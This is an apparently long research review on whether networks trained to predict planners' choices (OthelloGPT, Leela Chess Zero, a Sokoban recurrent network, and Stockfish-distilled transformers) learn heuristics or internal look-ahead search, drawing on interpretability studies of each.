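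One commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture an optimizer needs. The commenter argued that the belief that it needs iteration comes from search on graphs, and that the space of networks without iteration is large. Another commenter argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search within a forward pass. A third answered that large-scale training could have produced heuristics whose results merely look goal-directed. None of them offered evidence from inside a network.

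Millidge also connects amortization to shard theory, an account of how training on rewards shapes what a system values. According to the theory, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Training therefore leaves behind many habits, called shards, each of which becomes active in contexts like the ones that formed it. A robot rewarded for picking up litter would head for a can when it saw one, without calculating how much reward each route would bring. Millidge reads the theory as implicitly predicting that advanced AI will resemble such agents more than planners like AlphaGo, the Go program that combines networks with tree search.

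A network trained on a planner's moves would form habits in much the same way, with the recorded moves in place of rewards. But shard theory is about motives, so it suggests what a network without search might look like and provides no evidence that chess networks work that way.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Better evidence comes from studies of the internals of networks trained on tasks that a short algorithm solves exactly. These studies test the compression argument's claim that training will tend to find a short program where one exists. They can't show whether students search, because the networks weren't predicting planners.

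Addition has such a program, the column method that children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models with between 6 and 70 billion parameters answer prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They located the components involved by activation patching, which here meant replacing activations with those from an unrelated prompt. A few components carry the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and late layers produce the answer. When they replaced all other activations with averages, this part of the model retained 96 percent of its performance on their measure.

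They then looked at single neurons, the units whose outputs a layer combines. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent, in each middle or late layer were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. One fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8 and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 160, the only number that all three raise is 158, the right answer, though no neuron has done the subtraction. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

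In Llama3-8B, the researchers' main example, an automatic procedure sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into types of heuristic that they had defined. The model's accuracy was 95 percent before any neurons were switched off. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered it by an average of 29 points on prompts that fit the type, and by less on other prompts. Each answer relies on several types at once, so accuracy didn't collapse. In Pythia-6.9B, a model with public snapshots from its training, the researchers instead switched off the neurons that should matter for a particular prompt. Switching off 25 per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

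In those snapshots, Nikankin and colleagues also found no sign that training starts with heuristics and later replaces them with an algorithm. The fully trained model's heuristics appeared gradually from an early stage, and at each snapshot they accounted for an average of 79 percent of what all the heuristics contributed. The models still make mistakes that column subtraction would not. On the prompts they got wrong, the models had plenty of relevant heuristics, but together these gave the right number too little support.

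This is good evidence against the idea that training reliably finds the short program, but it has limits. People chose the categories of heuristic, and the models read numbers of up to three digits as single units, which makes the column method awkward to learn. Arithmetic is also a tiny part of what these models train on. As Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have found compact algorithms in small networks trained only on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Like those small networks, a student that only predicts one planner has a single task.

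### Othello by many partial rules

OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters and 8 layers whose only task is to predict legal moves in Othello. In this game, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change color. The network learns from lists of moves in random games and is never given the board, yet probes can read the board from its activations, and editing those activations changes which moves it predicts.

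Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, asked how the network works out the board and then the legal moves. For the second step, they looked for neurons that detect any of the game's 1,036 patterns, where a pattern is a particular line of discs that makes a particular move legal. They found 610 neurons that each detected some group of patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99 (the score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). At that threshold, neurons in three of the layers covered 75.2 percent of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6 percent with a threshold of 0.9 and no restriction to particular neurons.

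The network seems to work out the board with similar rules, some of them unreliable. One rule is roughly "if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". It is wrong in some positions, and later layers correct the mistake. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early in the game. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5 percent on average, so no single rule matters much. Lin and colleagues cannot rule out that the network also contains one succinct algorithm, but their best guess is that it has only the rules.

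In a follow-up, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board, to the output of each neuron. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network kept most of its accuracy when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but lost much of it when they removed the neurons.

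The other half of that layer did not fit short rules. Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the central squares, this nearly eliminated the corresponding move in 7.7 percent of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.76 percent of positions where another pattern made it legal. The tenfold difference indicates that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move usually survived, which they take as a sign that they missed other mechanisms.

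Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured how well the resulting predictions follow the rules. Across 1,000 games, the total probability that OthelloGPT gave to illegal moves was low but grew as the game went on, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. The move it ranks highest is almost always legal, so the error is hardly visible in its top choice alone. A program that applied the rules of Othello exactly would give illegal moves zero probability throughout the game.

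### Good predictions without the underlying law

Another method tests how a network learns something new, without examining its internals. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. The simulator used Newton's laws. If the network had learned them too, a little further training should have been enough for it to predict the force on each planet.

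The force predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for a formula that summarized the network's predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They got a different formula each time, such as a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses, and never Newton's law. A simple model with access to the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample. Vafa and colleagues compare their network to Kepler, who could predict orbits from geometric regularities without knowing about gravity. Similarly, a student might predict a planner's choices without reproducing how it makes them.

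They ran a related test on networks trained to predict Othello moves. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on 100 examples, and checked its answers on other games. A network that bases its answers on the board should give the same answer for two move sequences that lead to the same board, and should often give different answers for different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second. A transformer with the same architecture that had never trained on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

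Vafa and colleagues found that the trained networks tend to lump together different boards that allow the same legal moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Training on prediction had rewarded the network only for the distinctions that affect the next move. Similarly, in behavioral cloning, the loss doesn't reward the student for telling two positions apart if the planner plays the same move in both, even if they lead to entirely different search trees.

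Yuan and Søgaard (2025) read the Othello evidence more favorably. They trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board, with accuracies of up to 99 percent. The two results are compatible because a network can contain information about the board without relying on it when it learns an unrelated task from 100 examples. The tests by Vafa and colleagues are therefore better evidence of how these networks extend what they have learned than of how they predict an ordinary Othello move.

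### When heuristics add up to an algorithm

The word "heuristics" may understate what these networks do. One commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* pointed to a textbook circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps. The circuit adds correctly, but each part performs a trivial logical operation, and someone inspecting the parts one by one would see no algorithm. A program that checks for legal moves in a loop would also look like a collection of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks at once. The commenter proposed counting a set of rules as an algorithm if a short description can generate the whole set.

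The Othello patterns pass this test. Each of the 1,036 patterns consists of a square, one of eight directions and a number of discs to trap, and together they cover every combination that fits on the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* describes rules similarly, by a tile, a direction and a number of discs to flip. It is less clear whether the network's unreliable rules for working out the board have an equally short description.

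OthelloGPT may also rely on heuristics because of its architecture. Working out the board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, and the network has 8 layers. As another commenter explained, it can't feed the finished board from one move back into its early layers to process the next, so it has to combine partial results in parallel. A collection of approximate rules may be close to the best that such a network can do. If so, the Othello studies show the limits of a short forward pass, and a network with more layers or a working memory might learn a more systematic method.

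An algorithm can work without searching, however. Under the test adapted from Bush and colleagues, a network searches internally only if it represents candidate futures, evaluates them and chooses because of the evaluation. The arithmetic neurons raise the scores of several candidate answers, which is a kind of competition, but none represents what would follow from an answer. The Othello neurons check which moves the current board allows. Finding a precise algorithm behind either set of rules would weaken the claim that these networks rely on loose heuristics, but it wouldn't show that they plan.

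A set of simple rules could pass the test in other circumstances. On the tic-tac-toe board where X holds two opposite corners, one group of neurons might detect "if O takes this corner, X can threaten two lines", and similar groups might cover O's other moves. Each group only matches a pattern on the current board, but together they represent what follows from each candidate move. If the network then picks the move with the least damaging reply, it carries out a small search in parallel. A single rule that links "X holds opposite corners" directly to "take a side square" would give the same answer without representing any reply.

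Researchers could distinguish these two networks by intervening on their neurons. In the first, suppressing the neurons that represent X's double threat should make the network rate the corner as safe and change O's choice. The second network has no representation of the threat to suppress. The arithmetic and Othello experiments switched neurons on and off in a similar way, but their tasks involve no opponent's reply or other future event for the neurons to represent.

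## The middle view that networks learn a limited look-ahead

According to the middle view, training produces networks that combine stored patterns with a limited look-ahead. A group of neurons that detects "if O takes this corner, X can threaten two lines", for example, already looks two moves ahead. Stored patterns settle most positions, and looking a few moves ahead helps where the patterns mislead. The toy model from Hubinger and colleagues allows for such a mixture.

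On the middle view, gradient descent can build look-ahead one move at a time, which answers the objection that it would never build the first half of a search algorithm because half of one is useless. A network that represents what the opponent could capture next predicts a planner better than one that doesn't, and each further move corrects a few more errors. The number of layers limits how many moves ahead a network can look. If each further move takes at least one layer, a network with 15 layers can follow at most 15 moves, and probably far fewer, because it also has to process the board and choose a move. If this view is right, researchers should be able to find representations of future moves inside a network in positions that require calculation, and these should be weaker for moves further ahead.

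### A student of tree search

Leela Chess Zero's policy network is a direct test because its training task is to predict a planner's choices. The engine plays games against itself and runs a Monte Carlo tree search before each move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek describe this search in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. It starts from the current position many times, and in each position $x$ along the way it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

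$$Q(x,a)+c\,P(a\mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(x,b)}}{1+N(x,a)}.$$

Here $Q(x,a)$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached so far through that move, $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy network gives it, $N(x,a)$ is the number of visits it has received, and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. That term shrinks as a move collects visits. The search therefore begins with the moves that the policy network ranks highly and comes back to the ones that turn out well. When it stops, each move's share of the visits becomes the training target $\pi$, and the policy network's loss is

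$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{N(x,a)}{\sum_b N(x,b)},\qquad L=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\log P(a\mid x).$$

Suppose that a search makes 800 visits in a position with three legal moves (the numbers are invented):

| Move | Network's first guess | Visits | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rook move | 60% | 40 | 5% |
| Pawn move | 35% | 16 | 2% |
| Knight sacrifice | 5% | 744 | 93% |

The search finds that the sacrifice wins. A network that keeps the first guess has a loss of 2.83 here, while one that predicts the visit shares exactly has a loss of 0.30, so training rewards the network for predicting what the search will find.

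Leela is still a less pure example of predicting a planner's choices than the networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish. Its teacher relies on a policy network too, so a student can predict many of the visits by reproducing that network's initial move probabilities, and the search adds only corrections. In training games, the engine also adds random noise to these probabilities that no student can predict. The policy network shares its layers with a value network that learns to predict the result of the game, so a feature that researchers find in those layers could have come from training on either task.

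### Future moves inside one forward pass

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares at each of its 15 layers. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves on the squares involved in them.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as a move. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the player's moves in that line a probability above 10 percent, or if the full network gave any of them less than 50 percent. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict, since the third move depends on it. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White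 puts a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

The first experiment used activation patching, which replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. The altered square mattered most in the early layers, and the landing square of the first move (g6 in the example) mattered most in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the third move (h4) became important, although no piece would move there for another two turns. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50 percent into 13 percent. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to turn 50 percent into about 37 percent.

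Next, Jenner and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that copy information between squares, with a separate weight for each pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square, where the network needs it to choose the first move. Ablating that single connection, by setting its weight to zero, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would turn a probability of 50 percent into 18 percent. Ablating the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

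Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. The researchers identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move would put a rook on h4, for instance, they ablated the rook heads' connections out of h4, which could otherwise carry information about the consequences of having a rook there. In puzzles whose best line went beyond the third move, this ablation lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of cases. Ablating the heads for other pieces had little effect.

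This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the network works out part of a future position. The patching result alone could be explained by a stored pattern such as "an open line towards the king". If that pattern involved h4, the activations on h4 would matter even if the network represented no future move. It is harder to see why such a pattern would depend on the squares a rook could reach from h4 before any rook has arrived there.

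Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. Given the landing square of the first move, it found the best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 percent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself.

Leela meets part of the test for internal search adapted from Bush and colleagues. In these puzzles, it represents at least one future, and its choice depends on that representation. The piece-movement heads suggest that it also evaluates where the line leads, though nobody has identified the evaluation itself. The test also requires a comparison between several futures, which is missing.

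The opponent's role in the line is also unclear. A planner has to consider the opponent's replies, but patching the landing square of the reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so part of what they found may be specialized for sacrifices.

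### Longer lines and alternative lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) applied the same techniques to longer lines, including about 2,200 seven-move puzzles. The count starts with the move the network is about to play, so the seventh move is the player's fourth. A probe could still recover some information about that move, but its accuracy was low and only somewhat better than on a random network. Accuracy fell steadily for more distant moves, as expected under the middle view, and Cruz thinks seven moves is close to the limit.

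How much a future move matters depends on the kind of line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's landing square had a strong effect when the first two moves landed on one square, the next two on another, and the fifth on a third, as might happen when two sacrifices prepare a decisive move. It had almost no effect when the fourth and fifth moves landed on the same square, as when a player recaptures. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most in lines that end in checkmate, while a different head in the same layer was more active in other lines.

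A program that expands a tree of legal moves would treat all these lines alike. The dependence on context suggests instead a set of specialized parts that each handle a familiar kind of sequence. But the head from layer 12 responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or in moves three to five, and a stored pattern tied to one particular combination wouldn't transfer like that. Cruz concludes that these experiments can't settle whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching.

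Cruz also looked for evidence that the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two good first moves that Leela gave a probability of about one half each. Each first move had its own follow-up, and the four landing squares were all different. Patching the follow-up square of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The network therefore seems to hold information about both futures at once, with each supporting its own first move.

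This result is the closest the chess studies come to showing internal search, but it is also consistent with a weaker interpretation. A network's move probabilities always add up to one, so disrupting one line automatically favors its rival. The network may not compare the two lines until the output, where the move with the higher score is chosen. Even that would count as a small search if each score depended on evaluating where its line leads, but not if the network only recognized two familiar combinations and ranked them.

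### Right answers that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved. In the 2026 version of *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek turned to puzzles it got wrong. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations after any layer into move probabilities by leaving out what later layers would add. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first after some middle layer but not at the output. Using the earlier selection rules, they collected 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. They included a forgotten puzzle only if the network could find the player's remaining moves once the right first move was played.

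To check whether failed look-ahead explains the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them and got similar results. The third move's landing square was again unusually important in the middle and later layers. A probe could identify the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on the solved puzzles. Ablating only the connection from the third move's landing square to the first's still lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

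However, look-ahead was only part of what supported the right move. The researchers selected the forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Ablating the look-ahead connection removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, other connections or heuristics that happened to favor the same move kept it first.

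In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the right move remains the network's top choice until the last block of computation in the last layer. The move that replaces it is usually a quiet one. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57 percent of the forgotten ones involved a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of the solved ones. Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the last layers favor safe play, and tested this by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the network's activations. Using a handwritten formula from an old version of Stockfish to measure the opponent's threats, they estimated from ordinary positions which direction makes the network favor moves that reduce those threats. When they pushed the activations after layer 13 the opposite way, the network chose the right move in 71.7 percent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

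This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering uncovers an answer the network had already computed. In the general set, the same steering recovered 62.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Winning moves in puzzles tend to be aggressive, so steering towards aggression will find some of them by chance. The network also lost 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while gaining 519.

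When the network overrides the solution to a forgotten puzzle with a quiet move, it fails to predict the search it was trained to imitate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the right move, which received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. Measured by the training loss, the move probabilities one layer before the end were closer to the training target than the final output in 77.5 percent of cases. An earlier network guided the searches that trained this one, so the rerun may differ in detail from the original searches, but the margin is too wide for that to matter much.

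In ordinary games, the network plays much better with its last layer than without it. When the researchers held a tournament between the policies read from different layers, the full network reached a rating of 2268 and the policy from one layer earlier only 1670. With a gap that large, the stronger player should score about 97 percent of the points. Positions like the forgotten puzzles probably never occurred in training. A preference for safety that improves the prediction in most games will lower the average loss, even if it makes the prediction worse in a rare position that calls for a sacrifice. Defenders of cached heuristics expect training to work this way, and here it did so in a network that also looks ahead.

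The forgotten puzzles give mixed evidence of internal search. The network represents the winning line, and this raises the probability of the right move, but the network still chooses another move. The value network rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the chosen move in 97.0 percent of the puzzles. An outside program that compared these two ratings would therefore have corrected almost all of the errors with one move of added search.

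### A network that can use extra steps

Leela's policy network starts afresh with every position, whereas the Sokoban network is recurrent and carries activations from one step to the next. The Sokoban network applies three layers three times before each action, for nine sequential layers, and can continue working on the same plan at the next step. It was trained with rewards for pushing boxes onto targets, without examples of a planner's choices. It can therefore show what training can build, but it is poor evidence of what predicting a planner requires.

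Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps before acting and used probes to read its plan after each of the 15 extra rounds of computation. The plans became steadily better predictions of what the network later did. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and the long route's first step as planned. The network took the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases when the choice concerned the player's path, depending on the layer edited, and in 56 to 81 percent when it concerned a box's path. Random edits of similar size led it to take the long route in at most 34 percent of cases on average.

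Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that letting the network wait six steps raised its success rate by 4.7 percent, and that waiting helped more on levels with longer solutions. The network sometimes walks in circles before it makes an irreversible push, and its plan changes 60 percent faster during these detours than at other times. The researchers nevertheless reported, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had not found two plans at once, and their probes could not read a value for each plan. They also found no correlation between how much waiting helped on a level and how much work a standard search program needed for it.

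Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and came to a different conclusion. They could read the plan without probes. The network has separate sets of activations for different directions, and a high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. Its weights extend each route square by square. Obstacles contribute negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

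When two routes for a box compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers set the weights responsible for this suppression to zero, both routes remained active. They also prevented the network from retaining the 59 sets of activations that store routes, which lowered its success rate by 57.6 percent. Doing the same for the other 37 sets lowered it by 10.5 percent.

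This is the clearest case by the test for internal search. The network represents competing routes, removes blocked ones, and acts on the one that remains. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that it is a mesa-optimizer. Its evaluation is primitive, though, because the activations don't represent a route's length, even though every step reduces the player's reward. Routes grow a few squares at a time, so a shorter one usually connects box and target first and suppresses the other. This still seems to be a small search, because the network generates the routes for the level at hand and the outcome depends on whether they work, though it could also be described as a race that makes comparing routes unnecessary.

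The low-confidence result from 2024 is also a reason to be cautious about negative findings, because the network contained the competing routes but the researchers didn't yet know where to look for them.

Sokoban also suits this kind of network unusually well because there is no opponent, each move has a predictable local effect, and the activations are laid out on the same grid as the puzzle. The same weights can extend a route at every step, a kind of reuse that Ivan Vendrov thought only recurrent networks could exploit. Leela's network can't reuse a layer, and its 78 piece-movement heads are spread over all 15 layers, as if it had to learn the same moves again at each depth. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network.

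### What selected positions can show

The chess studies examined positions in which look-ahead was especially likely, and Jenner and colleagues explicitly don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their experiments can show that the mechanism exists and that some of the network's answers depend on it, but not how often it matters in ordinary games. The 22,500 puzzles are 2.5 percent of the 900,000 that the researchers started with, mainly because they excluded puzzles that the small network could solve, and Leela may look ahead in some of those too. Even the original 900,000 are unusual, because most chess positions have more than one reasonable move.

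Selection also affects the size of the results. A probe can reach 92 percent accuracy only if each position has one clear continuation to predict. In a quiet position with several good replies, there may be no single third move for the network to represent. Jenner and colleagues also required correct answers, which excluded positions where look-ahead finds the right move but the last layers override it. In the later study, there was more than one such "forgotten" puzzle for every three solved ones, so this exclusion hid a common kind of failure.

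A more representative experiment would use random positions from Leela's training games. Researchers could ablate the connections that carry information about future moves and measure how much worse the network predicts the search's results. If its predictions hardly worsened, look-ahead would be a real but minor part of how the network predicts its planner.

### Students trained only on Stockfish

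The networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained would be a cleaner test than Leela, since they learned only from Stockfish's outputs. Jenner and colleagues point out that one of them is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, so it may also have learned to look ahead or search. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that it may contain the same conflict between look-ahead and learned preferences. Both suggestions rest on its resemblance to Leela's network, and none of the studies of Leela or Sokoban described here examined the inside of a network trained only by distillation from Stockfish.

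Similar networks can learn different methods from different tasks. Leela's layers are also trained to predict game results, which might encourage look-ahead even if predicting the search did not. The students of Stockfish differ in how much they must compute internally. The one that predicts winning percentages evaluates one move at a time, so it could follow a line for each move without comparing the lines. The student trained by behavioral cloning has to rank all the legal moves in a single forward pass. If it compares lines of play, it must do so inside the network, where patching and ablation could detect the comparison.

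## How closely networks without added search match a planner's choices

Crude heuristics could produce a loose match with Stockfish, so the students that Ruoss and colleagues trained on it need an explanation only if they match it closely. The match can be measured by agreement, which is the percentage of positions in which the student picks Stockfish's move, or by playing strength, which is how well the student does in games. A student can play well with fairly low agreement, since many positions have several good moves, and it can lose games despite high agreement if its few different moves are blunders.

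### The ChessBench experiment

ChessBench, the dataset from Ruoss and colleagues, contains 10 million games with about 530 million different positions. Stockfish estimated the winning percentage for each legal move in those positions, producing 15.3 billion estimates. This would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing.

The largest student is a transformer with 270 million parameters in 16 layers, which learned to predict the winning percentage of a move in a given position. The researchers divided the range from 0 to 100 percent into 128 bins, and the network outputs a probability for each bin. The predicted percentage is the average of the bins' values, weighted by these probabilities.

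In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has only a few minutes, this student reached an Elo rating of 2895 against people, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site it reached only 2299, while its teacher reached 2713. On the Elo scale, a player who is $d$ points stronger should score about

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the available points, so the teacher should take about 92 percent of the points against its student.

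The student's rating of 2895 and the teacher's 2713 come from games against different opponents, so they don't show that the student overtook its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the student rated higher against people than against programs. People tend to resign lost games, whereas programs play on and give the student more chances to go wrong. Programs may also punish tactical mistakes more severely. And because people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, their ratings may not be on the same scale. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) avoid the word "grandmaster" for such networks. They point out that online ratings run well above ratings from games at a physical board, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

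The student also had a little help from search. The training labels gave every forced mate a value of 100 percent, so they did not favor quick mates over slow ones, and the student sometimes failed to make progress in won positions. When its five best moves all had predictions above 99 percent and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. This affected only games the student was already winning, but some of those wins might otherwise have become draws.

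### How often the students pick the teacher's move

Ruoss and colleagues give no agreement rate for the 270-million-parameter student. They do give rates for students with 9 million parameters, which trained on 1 million games:

| What the student predicts | Agreement with the teacher's move | Puzzles solved | Rank correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning percentage of each move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 0.259 |
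| Value of a position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.215 |
| The teacher's move (behavioral cloning) | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.116 |

A typical position has roughly 30 legal moves, so a random choice would match the teacher's only a few percent of the time. The last column shows how well the student ranks all the legal moves, where 1 means the teacher's exact order and 0 means no relation to it. If we ignore ties, a correlation of 0.259 means that the student orders about 63 percent of pairs of moves as the teacher does, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The students therefore reproduce the teacher's first choice much better than its ranking of the other moves.

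Behavioral cloning is the purest case of mapping patterns to actions, because the student ranks all the moves in a single forward pass. The other two students need a separate pass for each legal move, and the program then compares the results, which is already a search one move deep. If a student can match a planner only with this comparison, that is weaker evidence that stored patterns are enough.

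The table exaggerates the advantage of predicting each move's winning percentage, because that student had about 30 times as many training examples as the others. When all three students trained on 40 million examples, the two that predict values played about equally well, and both were about 250 Elo points stronger than the behavioral cloning student. Ruoss and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to information missing from the behavioral cloning student's labels, and suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would largely close it.

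Leela's policy network provides a rough check, since it learns from how a search distributes its visits among moves. Its rating was 2292 in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, almost the same as their largest student's 2299, so richer labels seem to help a network that answers in one pass. But the rating rose to 2418 when a program instead used Leela's value network to score the position after each legal move, so comparing positions one move ahead probably matters too.

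### Why agreement cannot reach 100 percent

Suppose that the teacher labelled the same position $x$ many times and chose move $a$ with probability $p(a\mid x)$. The best possible student would always pick the teacher's most frequent choice, so its expected agreement would be

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_a p(a\mid x)\Big].$$

As a hypothetical example, if two moves tied in a third of all positions and the teacher chose between them at random, even a perfect student would match the teacher's choice only 83 percent of the time. In ChessBench, ties are especially common in won positions, because all forced mates have the same value.

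The teacher's evaluations are also somewhat unreliable. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move and reused information from earlier evaluations in the same position, so it was less accurate on the moves it evaluated first. When Ruoss and colleagues gave it ten times as long, agreement rose only from 62.2 to 63.0 percent. The short time limit may add little noise, or a longer search may give cleaner labels that are harder to predict, so that the two effects nearly cancel out.

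No figure is available for how often this teacher would agree with itself, but the same engine run at different search depths provides a comparison. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) measured how often pairs of chess programs chose the same move in positions from human games. Stockfish at search depth 15 agreed with Stockfish at depth 11 in 69 percent of positions, with Stockfish at depth 9 in 63 percent, and with the strongest version of Leela they tested in only 47 percent. The comparison with the 63 percent in the table is loose because these programs are older and the positions are different. Still, programs that certainly search disagree with each other about as often as the small student disagrees with its teacher, so an agreement rate of 63 percent is no evidence that the student doesn't search.

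Agreement with the teacher isn't strong evidence that the student searches, either. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, an older type of network, without tuning it much. It solved only 17.3 percent of the puzzles but still agreed with the teacher in 37.6 percent of positions. A weak player can evidently find many of Stockfish's moves, probably because they are obvious ones such as recapturing a piece.

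Puzzles avoid most of the problem with ties because they have a single winning line. The largest student played the whole winning line in 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles, and its teacher did so in 99.8 percent. Both therefore played the same solution in at least 95.2 percent, which is the closest thing to an agreement rate for the largest student. Even the small students agreed with the teacher more often on puzzles than in ordinary positions, although a puzzle requires several correct moves in a row. Much of the disagreement in ordinary positions is probably between moves of nearly equal quality.

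A fairer measure would be the average winning percentage that the student gives away, according to the teacher:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\max_a Q(x,a)-Q(x,h(x))\Big],$$

where $h(x)$ is the student's move. Choosing another tied move costs nothing on this measure, while losing the queen costs a lot. It would also help to know how the losses are distributed. Strong chess players who reviewed the largest student's games found that most of its losses to other programs came from a single tactical blunder. If a student played perfectly in 98 percent of positions and blundered in the other 2 percent, it would blunder in more than half of all games in which it made 40 moves. A high agreement rate is thus compatible with the 414-point gap between student and teacher.

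### What added search contributes

The effect of search is easiest to see when the same network plays with and without it. The first two rows of this table come from Ruoss and colleagues' tournament. In the last column, the program runs 400 Monte Carlo tree search simulations per move.

| Network | Policy network alone | Value network, comparing all legal moves | With tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
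| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Largest student of Stockfish | Not applicable | 2299 (predicts each move's winning percentage) | Not tested |

Search adds 693 Elo points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to that of Leela, whose design derives from AlphaZero's. AlphaZero with search should therefore score about 98 percent against its policy network alone, and Leela about 96 percent. Comparing all legal moves one move deep provides less than a third of the improvement in each case. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also observes that a one-move search predicts moves better than a policy network alone.

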